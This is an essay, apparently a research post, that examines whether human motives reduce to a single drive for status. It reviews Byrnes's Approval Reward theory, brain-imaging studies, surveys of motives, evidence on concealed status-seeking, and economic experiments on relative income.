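Here too, there is a danger of applying the word "status" to whatever humans turn out to seek. Tyre acknowledged this in a footnote, comparing it to drawing a target around the place where an arrow landed. A participant in the discussion asked how the idea would help predict whether a man will spend the evening with friends or working on a project, since someone could explain either choice afterwards as a bid for status. Another replied that the idea still rules out a great deal, because most of the things the man could do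 that evening would bring him no status. That reply is fair if one knows beforehand which activities would bring him none.

A reviewer of Tyre's post tried to illustrate the same problem with an example from other primates. Grooming marks status in some species, but learning this did not make the reviewer want more grooming. The reviewer concluded that humans want only the particular thing we call human status. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody the reviewer knew would have admired the reviewer more for being well groomed, so someone who wanted admiration had no reason to want more grooming. Defining status in advance answers much of the objection, but it also makes it easier to find pursuits that bring no status.

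Tyre later said that his post was badly written and deserved the criticism. In his restatement, he drops the claim that evolution succeeded in aligning humans and argues only that one explanation of its failure is wrong or incomplete. According to that explanation, evolution can attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweetness, but never to an abstract idea. But status seems to be an abstract idea that people pursue with all their intelligence, so at least one such desire is possible.

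The restated claim is more plausible, and it conflicts with *Godshatter* less than Tyre suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that early brains could use only short-term desires, but he also allowed that evolution could in principle have produced a creature with one abstract aim. Neither Tyre nor Yudkowsky gives a reason to think status displaced the older rewards.

### How Approval Reward works

In 2025 Byrnes proposed a mechanism for status-seeking that he calls Approval Reward. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, which becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought it reward. Genes determine what counts as reward through dozens of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry.

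Byrnes suggests that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain, produces much of human social feeling. The circuit responds to what another person seems to feel, and it responds more strongly when the encounter matters more, which the body registers as arousal (eye contact raises it, for example). Whether the response is pleasant depends on whether the brain has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes calls the pleasure of a friend's happiness Sympathy Reward. Someone gets Approval Reward when a friend feels good about that person, or feels good while thinking about or dealing with that person. It is strongest with friends and people one admires, and their displeasure has the opposite effect.

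Several familiar motives would follow from this one reward. People who help a friend want the friend to know it, and they avoid blame when things go wrong. They want others to like and admire them, which is the desire for status. They follow the norms of people they look up to, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. They also criticise people who break those norms, because doing so leads their friends to associate them with the norms' defenders. Byrnes thinks that even people who rebel against convention have usually taken their standards from somebody else they admire.

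The reward also occurs, more weakly, when a person imagines approval. Someone who puts on the kind of jeans her friends like may feel a little pride before any of them has seen her. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do something like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When somebody important to him praises one of his essays, he immediately wants to reread it, and he eventually realised that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph. If he is right, imagined approval can reward a person even for what she does in secret.

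The theory is still mostly a hypothesis. Byrnes says that nobody has yet identified the cells that would class people as friends or enemies. The figure of 10,000 is a guess. The claim that people have a motive they do not notice is also hard to refute by asking them about it. The theory is most useful as an example of how a brain could produce status-seeking without containing a definition of status.

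Approval Reward also gives the single-drive account only limited support, because it would be one of dozens of innate drives. Byrnes thinks that other circuits produce love, lust, loneliness, play, the wish to make others afraid and a general interest in other people. He also suggests that sociopaths, who show unusually little physiological arousal, feel Approval Reward weakly or not at all but feel hunger as much as anyone. If so, the single-drive account implies that they should want very little once they are fed and comfortable. That prediction seems unlikely to hold, although testing it would require separating a lack of interest in admiration from a desire to have power or be feared, which the definition of status excludes.

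The desire for approval also depends on people having other likes and dislikes. Suppose every resident of a town wanted only the others' admiration. Nobody would then have any reason to admire tennis more than accounting. A reader put a version of this objection to Byrnes, arguing that Approval Reward could sustain the punishment of norm-breakers but could not have started it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for reasons unrelated to standing, as when two sisters disagree about whether the family should order pizza or sushi. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at those who oppose what they like. A person can then show anger to signal what she likes.

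The objection rules out a population that values nothing except status, but a defender of the narrower claim can reply that basic needs could supply the initial likes and dislikes. A group that needs food, for example, has reason to admire a good hunter. Once people admire each other, they can come to enjoy an activity only because others enjoy it, and that activity may have nothing to do with food. Byrnes expects such semi-arbitrary contests to arise, and tennis could be one of them.

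### Where approval and prestige come apart

Byrnes mentions a rival theory in which people always aim at prestige, and everything else he attributes to Approval Reward is a means to it. Under this theory, someone would bring Zoe good news so that she admires them a little more in future. In Byrnes's own theory, Zoe's pleasure during the conversation is already the reward, and any later admiration is a bonus. He thinks his theory is correct but calls the dispute minor, because both theories predict roughly the same behaviour.

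The prestige theory and Byrnes's theory probably make the same predictions in everyday life, but one can construct cases where they differ. Suppose a visitor has good news for Zoe, who has a memory disorder and will have forgotten the visit by evening, and nobody else will ever hear of it. He can tell her himself or let a nurse do it. If he wants prestige, he gains nothing either way, and if he only wants Zoe to be happy, he has no preference, since she will be equally happy. Byrnes's theory implies that he would still rather tell her himself, because he would be there when her face lit up. Many people would probably share that preference, although a defender of the prestige theory could call it a habit formed with friends who do remember.

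Another case is a novelist who asks a friend for an opinion on a poor manuscript. Praise would please the novelist now, while honest criticism would hurt but earn the friend more respect a year later. Approval Reward favours praise, and Byrnes lists sugar-coating and flattery among its effects, whereas a friend who cared only about prestige would be frank. But a patient approval-seeker might also be frank to earn the novelist's later gratitude, so the example distinguishes the two motives only if we know how patient the friend is.

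Flattery distinguishes the theories more clearly. Byrnes argues that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers because flattery feels good, even though a leader known for enjoying it is likely to lose respect. He also suggests that people might become addicted to sycophantic digital companions. A chatbot's compliments don't raise a person's standing, so someone who wants prestige and understands this should not care about them.

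Byrnes also describes an eight-year-old boy who begs an adult to watch him beat a difficult opponent in a video game. The adult says he does not care, watches, says so again and leaves. The boy thanks him, beaming. According to Byrnes, the boy assumes that everyone shares his excitement and so experiences the adult as impressed. He gets most of the pleasure of status without gaining any. A model of the single-drive player therefore has to use the esteem she believes she receives, which may differ from her neighbours' actual opinion of her.

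These cases affect what the supposed single value is. If Byrnes is right, the underlying reward comes from other people's good feelings towards oneself, and either affection or admiration can provide it. An unsuccessful player whose friends are fond of her would receive plenty. The 2015 research review treats belonging and status as different motives, so reducing human values to a reward that covers both would not reduce them to status.

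### What brain scans show

The best-known neural evidence comes from two experiments published in the same issue of the journal *Neuron*. Both used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. They focused mainly on the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards.

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people during two tasks. In one, the participants chose among three cards to try to win money. In the other, they saw appraisals of their character from fictitious evaluators who had supposedly read their answers to a personality questionnaire. Good appraisals and money activated overlapping parts of the striatum. According to Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better*, the region did not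 respond to neutral comments or to rounds of the card game in which a player broke even.

Zink, Tong and colleagues studied rank instead of reputation in *Know Your Place* (2008). Their 72 participants played a computer game for money while the researchers occasionally showed them the picture and score of a better and a worse player. Those players were also fictional, and the researchers had fixed all the results in advance. According to a press release from the team's institute, NIMH (*Human Brain Appears “Hard-Wired” for Hierarchy*, 2008), the ventral striatum, the lower part of the region, responded to a possible rise or fall in rank as much as to winning money. Participants knew the other players' scores could not affect their winnings, and the researchers had told them to ignore those scores.

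The experiment also compared a stable hierarchy with one in which participants could move up or down. Brain areas involved in emotion became active when the hierarchy was unstable. When a result threatened to lower their rank, the participants who felt happiest at the top of this hierarchy showed the strongest response in areas that NIMH associates with emotional pain.

These results are difficult to explain if people want rank only because it brings money, since rank brought none in the game. But the participants could have learned to respond to rank over a lifetime in which higher rank usually did bring benefits. Scans of adults cannot separate the effects of genes from those of experience, so the term "hard-wired" in the press release goes too far.

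The two experiments also didn't quite measure status. Participants in the game believed their rank reflected their skill, so a rise may have pleased them because it meant they were playing well. Nobody deferred to them or expressed admiration for them. The appraisals of character come closer, but being thought a good person by strangers may mean being liked as much as being respected. *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007) is even further from status, because it provides evidence of concern with relative position rather than respect. Pairs of people did the same estimation task in adjacent scanners, and how much one was paid changed the response in the other's ventral striatum.

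*For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008), a commentary on the two *Neuron* papers, described the activity as a common signal of reward for money, praise and status. Every account of human motives needs something like a common signal, so finding one doesn't show that the brain is pursuing a single thing. Someone choosing between an evening's overtime and an evening of tennis must compare them somehow, even if she values them for unrelated reasons. A scanner that recorded the mixed player's total scores for tennis and accounting would detect a single signal, even though the player values the two activities in different ways.

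Different goals can also share a learning signal. Many imaging studies connect the ventral striatum with prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected. If she expected 2 units and received 3, the error is +1, and she raises her estimate of the value of what she has just done. The calculation is the same whether the units came from applause, money or fruit juice. The overlap also doesn't show which reward is basic. It supports the claim that people want money for the sake of status no better than the claim that they want status for the sake of money.

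Activity in the same region need not involve the same cells, since even a small volume of a brain scan contains many thousands of them. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a 2022 review, describes recordings from individual cells in macaques. It reports that some cells in the ventral striatum changed their activity when the monkey saw the face of a dominant or subordinate animal, and that these cells overlapped little with those that responded to juice. But the monkeys were seeing faces of animals of different rank, not gaining rank themselves, so the finding is more a reason for caution about scans than evidence that monkeys value rank and juice separately.

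*Neural mechanisms of social dominance*, a 2015 review, lists six brain regions that studies repeatedly connect with perceiving and learning about dominance, including the amygdala, the hippocampus, the striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that in monkeys, the amount of grey matter in the amygdala, the hypothalamus and some other areas varies with rank. The number of regions involved does not show how many desires people have, because a person with only one goal would still have to recognise faces, remember who outranks whom and plan. When people learned the ranks of a group of men and of a group of planets, the front part of the hippocampus tracked both hierarchies, so some of this activity is not specifically social.

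The field also has no agreed definition of social reward. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments with 42,118 human participants and animals. In human studies the term covers smiles, attractive faces, signs of approval and sharing with another person, while in rodent studies it covers play, grooming and huddling. Most experiments with people used only visual material such as pictures, although watching others and interacting with them produce very different patterns of brain activity. A result about social reward may therefore have little to do with prestige.

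Stijovic and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether social rewards are primary, like food, or whether infants learn to value company because it brings food and shelter. If infants learn to value approval in the same way, status began as an instrumental value.

The evidence for separate drives is better for bodily needs. One group of cells in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry and another nearby group when it is full, and each inhibits the other. The hunger cells also raise pain tolerance, and the fullness cells increase sex drive. This evidence doesn't contradict the 2018 commenter's claim, which exempts basic needs. To refute that claim with similar evidence, researchers would have to find comparable circuits for curiosity, play or friendship and show that they work independently of approval. Byrnes expects such circuits to exist, but for humans this is still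 largely a prediction.

### One learner or several

Simulations can show whether separate drives would be useful to a creature with many needs. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) built artificial agents that had to keep several internal quantities near set levels, much as an animal regulates food, water and temperature. One kind of agent had a single learner, trained on an overall measure of how well the agent was meeting all its needs. The other had a separate learner for each need. Each learner scored the available actions by how much they would help with its own need, and the agent took the action with the highest total score.

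The agents with separate learners performed better overall, adapted more easily when the environment changed, and lost less performance as needs were added. They also explored without being specifically instructed to, because a learner whose need remained unmet kept pushing the agent to try other actions. A single learner has to infer from one number which needs an action has helped, and this becomes harder as the number of needs grows.

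This gives some support to Yudkowsky's picture, since it suggests why evolution might keep drives separate even in animals that learn well. But both kinds of agent in the simulations had several needs, and neither wanted one thing and used everything else as a means to it. Such an agent might do well with one learner, because it would not have to combine several needs into a single number. The needs that Dulberg and colleagues simulated were also bodily ones, which defenders of the status claim usually exempt.

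### Power and pleasure as rivals

The evolutionary argument for status as the one drive behind human variety could also support other candidates. A commenter on Tyre's post relayed the view that status is only a proxy for power, meaning influence over the future. Power helps with almost any aim, so in every environment selection would have favoured creatures that sought it. Tyre's evidence fits this view as well as his own. People who spend thirty years becoming generals or chief executives gain both admiration and control, and the markers of power vary between societies just as much as those of status.

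People might seek power without an innate desire for it. Byrnes makes this point in *Social status part 2/2* about leading, which he defines as getting one's own way when preferences conflict. Someone who leads can eat when she is hungry and steer the conversation to whatever she is curious about, so every desire she has gives her a reason to lead. He compares this with the reasons people avoid things. People avoid playing with loaded guns only because of what they have learned, and large harmless spiders only because of an innate reaction, but they avoid cliffs both because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights. Byrnes thinks that innate drives do contribute to the wish to lead, but that these are drives to feel admired and to feel feared, not a drive to lead as such.

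Power and status don't always go together. An unknown adviser who writes a president's policies has a lot of power but little public admiration, while a ceremonial monarch may have the reverse. If status were the single drive, everyone should prefer to be the monarch, and if power were, everyone should prefer to be the adviser. Since each position appeals to some people, neither account is likely to be right for everybody. Power is also less plausible as the one basic value to the extent that people want it in order to get other things. A desire for power would then explain why their strategies are similar, but they would need other desires for those strategies to serve.

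Pleasure was proposed as the single value even earlier than status. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight describes a common argument that people simply do what feels good, and that evolution determined what feels good. The argument can accommodate every reward in *Godshatter*, including status, and a common signal in the striatum is at least as consistent with a single drive for pleasure as with one for admiration. On this view, the tennis champion wants applause because it is pleasant, and she would want something else if that were more pleasant.

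A reward can shape what people want without being what they want. A mother whose brain rewarded her for caring for her child may now want the child to be safe, and she would refuse a drug that made her feel just as content while the child was in danger. Yudkowsky's example of brains set to maximum happiness relies on the same kind of refusal. Saying that people want pleasure also does little to shorten the description of human values. Predicting what the champion will do still requires a list of what pleases her, which would include tennis, applause, chocolate, her friends and the music she plays when she is alone.

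## Surveys of human motives and the place of status among them

Psychologists study what people want by asking them, and by comparing people who have what they want with people who don't. The fullest case of this kind for status is *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, in which Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland bring together studies from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics and public health. They argue against several well-known lists of basic human motives that leave status out, and against some psychologists' view that people want status only because it helps them to be liked.

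### The case that status is fundamental

Anderson and colleagues took four criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories of motivation and derived nine predictions from them. A fundamental motive must be widespread, though some people may feel it more strongly than others. It must also be independent of other motives, be important to long-term health and well-being, and produce many kinds of thought, feeling and action.

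| Prediction | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People with higher status are happier | In a study covering 123 countries, people who felt respected reported greater well-being |
| They have higher self-esteem | Pupils whose classmates rated them as respected and influential thought better of themselves |
| People with low status have worse health | Of 106 volunteers exposed to a cold virus, those who ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to develop an infection |
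| People monitor status closely | Members of a new group can judge each other's status accurately after one short session |
| They act to gain or keep status | Designers at one firm spent extra time on creative ideas to raise their standing with colleagues |
| They prefer settings that give them status | Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title |
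| They react strongly to threats to their status | Across 208 studies, stress hormones rose over three times as much when others might judge a performance badly |
| Status matters apart from belonging | People told that their group wanted them as leader gained self-esteem, however accepted they felt |
| The desire appears across cultures, ages and personalities | Office workers in the United States sought respect by showing competence, and those in Latin America by showing warmth |

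*The nine predictions, with one finding for each.*

Some of this evidence would fit other motives equally well. For example, basketball teams block more shots against rivals. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as competition for status, but the players may simply want to beat that team. The results are more informative where status and popularity require different behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told participants to make a partner like them. The participants smiled, agreed and gave compliments, but did not boast about their abilities. People also avoid asking for help when they want respect, even though asking a favour can make them more likeable.

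In another experiment, researchers increased participants' desire for status by asking them to imagine starting a job with good prospects of promotion. The participants then overrated themselves on skills that would impress colleagues in that job, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic ability. This result, like the difference between workers in the United States and Latin America, is what one would expect if people sought status wherever they could get it.

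The claim that people want status for its own sake rests mainly on studies that compare status with belonging. In several of them, status still predicted happiness, self-esteem or depression after researchers controlled for how well liked or accepted each person was. But if belonging is measured poorly, status can seem to matter in its own right when it doesn't. Even if happiness depended only on belonging, status scores could still predict it, because well-liked people also tend to have status and their scores would reflect some of the belonging that the questionnaire missed.

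The leadership experiment in the table avoids this problem. The researchers gave participants false reports of how many group members had nominated them as leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Each report affected self-esteem independently. Anderson and colleagues use this result to show that the desire for status does not derive from the need to belong, and it is the best evidence in the review that status is a motive of its own. But being wanted as a member raised self-esteem whether or not anyone wanted the participant as a leader, so the result is equally good evidence that the need to belong does not derive from the desire for status, and therefore that status is not the only motive.

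Anderson and colleagues say that status need not take priority over belonging, and none of their nine predictions concerns whether other motives are really desires for status. To test that, researchers would have to check whether friendship, curiosity and care for one's children still matter to people after accounting for the respect each brings. Even strong statements about status usually make exceptions. The economist John Harsanyi, quoted in Scientific American's *The Psychology of Social Status*, thought status seemed to be the most important incentive in social behaviour "apart from economic payoffs".

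The study of 123 countries, which covered more than 60,000 people, comes closest to ranking motives across cultures. It compared how well the satisfaction of different needs predicted well-being. Respect was the strongest predictor of positive and negative feelings, ahead of mastery and other social needs. Nobody had to admit to wanting respect, so modesty is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers measured respect by asking whether people felt treated with respect and were proud of something. A clerk can treat every customer with respect without admiring any of them, and someone can be proud of a garden that no one else has seen. The study is therefore better evidence that people need decent treatment than that they want prestige.

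### How many dimensions people's goals have

Theorists who list human motives choose which ones to include. Probably the most famous list is Abraham Maslow's 1943 hierarchy, which runs from bodily needs through safety, love and esteem to the need to fulfil one's potential. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues later revisited it in the light of evolutionary theory in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*. The 2018 commenter's claim about status resembles a version of Maslow's pyramid in which love and self-fulfilment are part of esteem. Testing whether the levels are really separate requires a method that does not assume the answer.

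In *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) identified 1,060 English words that name possible goals. They reasoned that a language will have words for the goals its speakers care about. In their first two studies, 1,026 people rated how committed they were to pursuing or avoiding these goals.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings on which people differ most, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. If people who are keen on fame also tend to be keen on wealth, both words will have large weights, or loadings, on the same component.

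Four components appeared consistently: Prominence, Inclusiveness, Negativity Prevention and Tradition. A shorter questionnaire gave the same structure in five further studies with 1,396 people. The four components also related differently to personality, mood and the satisfaction of psychological needs, which suggests that they are distinct.

A single drive for status should produce a different pattern, in which a person's commitment to a goal depends on how much she wants status and how much esteem the goal brings. In the tennis player's home town, where tennis, accounting and friendship earn 3, 2 and 1 units of esteem, a typical resident might rate her commitment to them as 3, 2 and 1. A resident who cared twice as much about status would give ratings of 6, 4 and 2. Everybody's ratings would be multiples of the same three numbers, so the analysis would find one component, and people who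 were keener on one pursuit would be keener on all of them.

Finding four components is evidence against this simple version, but a single drive for status could still produce them, because different communities admire different things. If half the sample came from the town where tennis earns only 0.5, each person's ratings would be multiples of either 3, 2 and 1 or 0.5, 2 and 1, and the analysis would find two components. Four components could come from a population in which some circles admire ambition, others kindness, others caution and others piety.

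Researchers could test this reply by repeating the analysis within one close-knit community, where nearly everyone gains esteem for the same things. If status is the only drive, the four components should merge into roughly one. If they remain distinct, a defender would have to attribute them to differences in ability. A shy person, for example, might seek respect through kindness because she cannot get it through leadership. That may be true of some people, but showing it would require measuring their abilities separately.

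The number of components is also not a count of human values, because the method uses only differences between people. If all 1,026 participants had been equally committed to keeping their children alive, or had wanted status equally, that shared value would have contributed nothing to any component. The four components describe the main ways people's goals vary, and people could share many other values.

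### What Prominence contains

Prominence resembles status but is probably broader. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement and power belong to a region called self-enhancement, opposite benevolence and universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare. In *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022) compared this arrangement with their own by studying goals that most people try to avoid. They sorted these goals, or vices, into Elitism, Rebellion and Disrepute. They then mapped goals statistically, placing two close together when the same people tend to be committed to both.

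Both Prominence and Schwartz's self-enhancement lay opposite Disrepute on these maps. If their positions are similar because their content is similar, Prominence includes achievement and power as well as respect. The definition of status excludes power, and a person can want to achieve something whether or not anyone admires it. Prominence, the component that looks most favourable to the single-drive account, may therefore combine several separate motives that tend to occur in the same people.

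The maps also weaken one argument against the single-drive account. Schwartz's circle suggests that people who want to rise above others tend to care less about others' welfare, which would be odd if people sought success and a reputation for kindness for the same reason. But Wilkowski and colleagues found that the opposite of a value was a vice rather than another value, with Elitism opposite Inclusiveness and Rebellion opposite Tradition. On this evidence, commitment to Prominence does not imply indifference to kindness, so the two could still serve the same end.

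According to Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior*, researchers working from evolutionary theory identified 15 motives in five groups: environmental, physiological, reproductive, psychological and social. They used survey answers to draw a network of connections between the motives, and status and play were central to it. They attribute this to status helping people gain access to resources and play helping them develop skills.

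In this explanation, status is useful for getting other things, whereas the single-drive account needs other things to be useful for getting status. The network alone is probably not enough to distinguish the two. Money would be central in a network of purchases because people use it to buy nearly everything, though few people want banknotes for their own sake, but a motive that all the others served would also be central. Play was also as prominent as status in the findings, so an argument from centrality would support a single drive for play equally well.

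### People who want status but not belonging

If status and belonging are separate motives, some people should want a lot of one and little of the other. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, looked for such people in two studies with 591 participants. They compared the desire for status and the desire to be liked and accepted, which they called inclusion, with three personality traits that vary in the general population: grandiose narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to manipulate others) and psychopathy.

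People who scored high on these traits generally wanted status more than other people with the same desire for inclusion, and wanted inclusion less than other people with the same desire for status. This pattern held for the parts of the traits that involve boldness or hostility, but not for the parts that involve impulsiveness.

These results fit poorly with the idea that one reward produces both motives. Either affection or admiration can provide Byrnes's Approval Reward, so it would not by itself explain why someone craves only admiration. His suggestion that sociopaths feel this reward weakly or not at all is also hard to reconcile with the finding that people high in psychopathy tend to want respect. But the participants came from the general population, so probably few of them were sociopaths in the clinical sense.

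Mahadevan and Jordan add that desires for status and inclusion often go together. They suggest that both may reflect a wish for social validation, or that people may believe getting one will help them get the other. A mixed account fits both explanations, since two motives can share a cause without either being a means to the other.

Another explanation for the link with dark traits is that people who don't mind seeming arrogant may be more willing to admit to wanting admiration, even if they want it no more than others do.

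### Whether people hide the motive

The economist Robin Hanson and others have argued that people hide their desire for status, even from themselves. If they do this often, questionnaires will produce a long list of apparently separate motives even if most of them are desires for status.

There is good evidence that people are reluctant to admit that they seek status. Kim and Pettit (2015), in *Status Is a Four-Letter Word*, report six studies in which participants consistently said they strove for status less than others did. This cannot be true of people in general. If participants rate their own striving at 4 out of 7 on average and everybody else's at 5, they must be understating their own, overstating other people's, or both.

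The gap was smaller among people who cared less about the impression they made or were less able to manage it, so some of it seems to come from a desire to look good. Self-deception may account for some of the remaining gap, and so may a tendency to overestimate how much other people want status. Kim and Pettit interpret their findings as concealment, but to the extent that people exaggerate the motive in others, casual observations that everyone is chasing status are less trustworthy.

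Pettit has also described a kind of self-deception. He told Forbes, in remarks that appear in NYU Stern's *Prof. Nathan Pettit discusses his research on status-seeking*, that people do not admit to themselves that others dislike their striving for status. That is a mistake about how others will react, and someone could make it while knowing that she wants to be admired.

Five studies in Choi and Anderson's *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) show why people would benefit from hiding a desire for status. The 1,811 participants were all from the United States. In the first two studies, employed people rated colleagues whom the researchers had picked at random from a list each participant supplied. They gave less respect and admiration to colleagues who seemed to want status more, mainly because they thought those colleagues more selfish. The relationship was weak. A colleague one standard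 deviation higher in apparent desire for status received about an eighth of a standard deviation less status.

Surveys of this kind cannot show whether people dislike colleagues who seem to crave status or attribute that craving to colleagues they already dislike. In the third study, 606 participants therefore read about an imaginary colleague, Kevin or Katherine, who was hard-working, pleasant and willing to make sacrifices for the organisation. One version attributed this behaviour to a desire for status, another to a desire for achievement, and a third gave no motive. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the status-seeker's status at 4.79 on average, compared with 5.91 for the achiever and 5.87 for the colleague with no stated motive.

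The description of the status-seeker also said that he was more willing to help when others would find out. Many people would think less of him for that, whatever his motive. Choi and Anderson avoided this problem in their final study by showing 387 participants a chart of Kevin's personality instead of a description. Participants rated him 4.09 on average when the chart placed his desire for status above that of 96 per cent of people, and 5.20 when it placed it above that of only 4 per cent. These are extreme cases, so the penalty for an ordinary desire for status may be much smaller.

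A reputation for helpfulness reduced the penalty. When the chart also showed that Kevin was strongly team-oriented, the averages were 5.00 and 5.42. In another study, participants gave 4.03 to a Kevin who wanted status to advance his own career, 4.68 to one who wanted it to help his team, and 5.37 to one whose motives the researchers did not mention. Someone who wants status therefore has a reason to hide the desire or, if she cannot hide it completely, to say that she wants it for the good of others.

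The experiments show that concealment would be rewarded, but they don't show how often people conceal. They also seem to conflict with earlier findings that people who reported a stronger desire for status tended to gain more of it. Choi and Anderson suggest that observers may be bad at detecting the desire, partly because people hide it. If so, at least some ambitious people hide it from their colleagues but report it on a questionnaire. This fits ordinary discretion better than self-deception, since people could not report a motive they were unaware of.

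### What concealment could explain

People could easily distort a ranking of motives by understating how much they care about status. Suppose a man would honestly rate status 6 out of 7 and caring for his family 5, but takes two points off status because it sounds vain. His answers will then rank family first. If most people do the same, status will rank below family in every country where vanity is embarrassing. The average rating for status is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of its importance.

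Wilkowski and colleagues found that the average participant said they were committed to avoiding the goals the researchers classed as Elitism. A desire for status may also explain this answer, since people who want to be above others have a reason to deny it, and calling oneself inclusive is a respectable way to do so. An answer in favour of inclusiveness could therefore come from someone who cares about outsiders or from someone who wants to appear to care.

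Four separate components are harder to explain by concealment. If three people's true ratings for a status goal are 3, 5 and 7, and each understates their rating by two points, they report 1, 3 and 5. The average falls, but the differences between the ratings stay the same, and principal component analysis uses only those differences. The number of components therefore doesn't change if everyone understates their ratings by the same amount.

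People probably differ in how much they conceal. Franker people would give higher ratings to fame, prestige and every other goal that sounds like status, which could create one extra component. Prominence might partly reflect these differences in frankness. But they would not separate Inclusiveness from Tradition or from Negativity Prevention, since none of these is embarrassing to want.

A defender who attributes all four components to hidden status-seeking would have to suppose that different people disguise the same desire in different ways, some as kindness, some as respect for tradition and some as a wish to avoid trouble. This adds self-deception to the earlier reply about communities that admire different things. The prediction about a close-knit community stays the same, and the defender must also explain why anyone seeking admiration would choose to be known for avoiding trouble.

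People have reason to understate their desire for status but little reason to invent one, so admissions of the desire deserve more trust than denials. It would be reasonable to raise one's estimate of how much people want status after reading Choi and Anderson. But this doesn't settle how much of a person's reported interest in friends or beetles is genuine, because people also have reasons to be honest about what they enjoy, such as finding others who enjoy it too.

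## Choices and happiness when relative standing changes

If people want wealth only for the standing it brings, they should place no value on a pay rise that everyone receives. Wealth is a favorable test for the single-drive account, since few pursuits look more like a contest for status than getting rich. Researchers have tested this prediction by asking people to choose between imaginary societies and by comparing the satisfaction of people with different incomes.

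### The degree of positionality

Economists measure how much people care about relative income by the degree of positionality, g, which is the share of the benefit of extra income that comes from having more relative to others. In the simplest formula, the value of a person's income to her is that income minus g times the average income of other people. She does not care what others earn if g is 0, and she cares only about the gap between her income and their average if g is 1. If g is 0.4 and everyone's income rises by $1,000, the increase in other people's incomes reduces her benefit by $400, so she gains as much as she would if her income alone rose by $600.

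The single-drive account predicts a g of 1 for money beyond what basic needs require. But competition for scarce goods, such as the only house by a lake, could also produce a g of 1.

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked American students whether they would rather earn $50,000 where others earn $25,000 or $100,000 where others earn $200,000. If g is the share of an extra dollar's benefit that comes from improving one's position relative to others, the first option is worth 50 − 25g in thousands of dollars and the second 100 − 200g, so the first is better when g is above about 0.29. A student could therefore choose to be poorer but ahead while still getting about 70 per cent of the benefit of an extra dollar from the dollar itself. Some economists prefer a formula in which people care about the ratio of their income to the average instead of the gap, but this only raises the threshold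 to a third.

In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) report that about 48 per cent of students preferred the society where they would be ahead. This shows only that about half had a g, the weight placed on relative income, above 0.29, not that half wanted money for status. The other half are more informative, because a student who cared only about relative income would never have chosen to earn half the average. Basic needs can't explain their choice, since even the lower income on offer, $50,000, covered food and shelter in 1998.

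The share was much lower for vacations, with only 20 per cent preferring one week when others had none to two weeks when others had four. Fewer students made this choice even though it requires a slightly lower g, 0.25. Concern about relative standing was strongest for the students' own attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Solnick and Hemenway's summaries of their results, which also put intelligence near the top. In their later survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), health and safety were among the least positional.

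Praise from a supervisor is already a form of status, so its place near the top is unsurprising. Attractiveness and intelligence help people compete for partners and jobs, so someone might want to be ahead in them for that reason alone. A defender of the single-drive account can exempt health and safety as basic needs, but would find it harder to exempt a second week of holiday.

### Measuring g more closely

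One question only shows whether a person's g is above or below a threshold. Alpizar and colleagues narrowed the range by asking 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of questions. Each student imagined a grandchild and judged in which of two societies the grandchild would be more content. In the first, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average was 360,000. In the second, the average stayed at 240,000, while the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over the series. A student who chose the second society when the grandchild earned 285,000 there, but not at 270,000, would give up between 15,000 and 30,000 colones to lower the average by 120,000, so that student's g is between 0.125 and 0.25.

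The mean for income was 0.40, or 0.45 with the ratio formula. So, on average, a rise in income that everyone gets is worth more than half as much as one that only one person gets. The students also answered similar questions about four goods that the grandchild's employer would provide.

| | Gap formula | Ratio formula | Ratio formula, without uniform answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
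| Car | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.40 | 0.45 | not reported |
| Insurance | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Vacation | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

*Mean g in the study by Alpizar and colleagues. The last column leaves out students who gave the same extreme answer for every good.*

Alpizar and colleagues prove that g for income is an average of the g values of the things people buy, weighted by how much of an extra dollar people spend on each. If people cared only about relative income, g would be 1 for everything they bought, including insurance, but it is well below 1 for all four goods.

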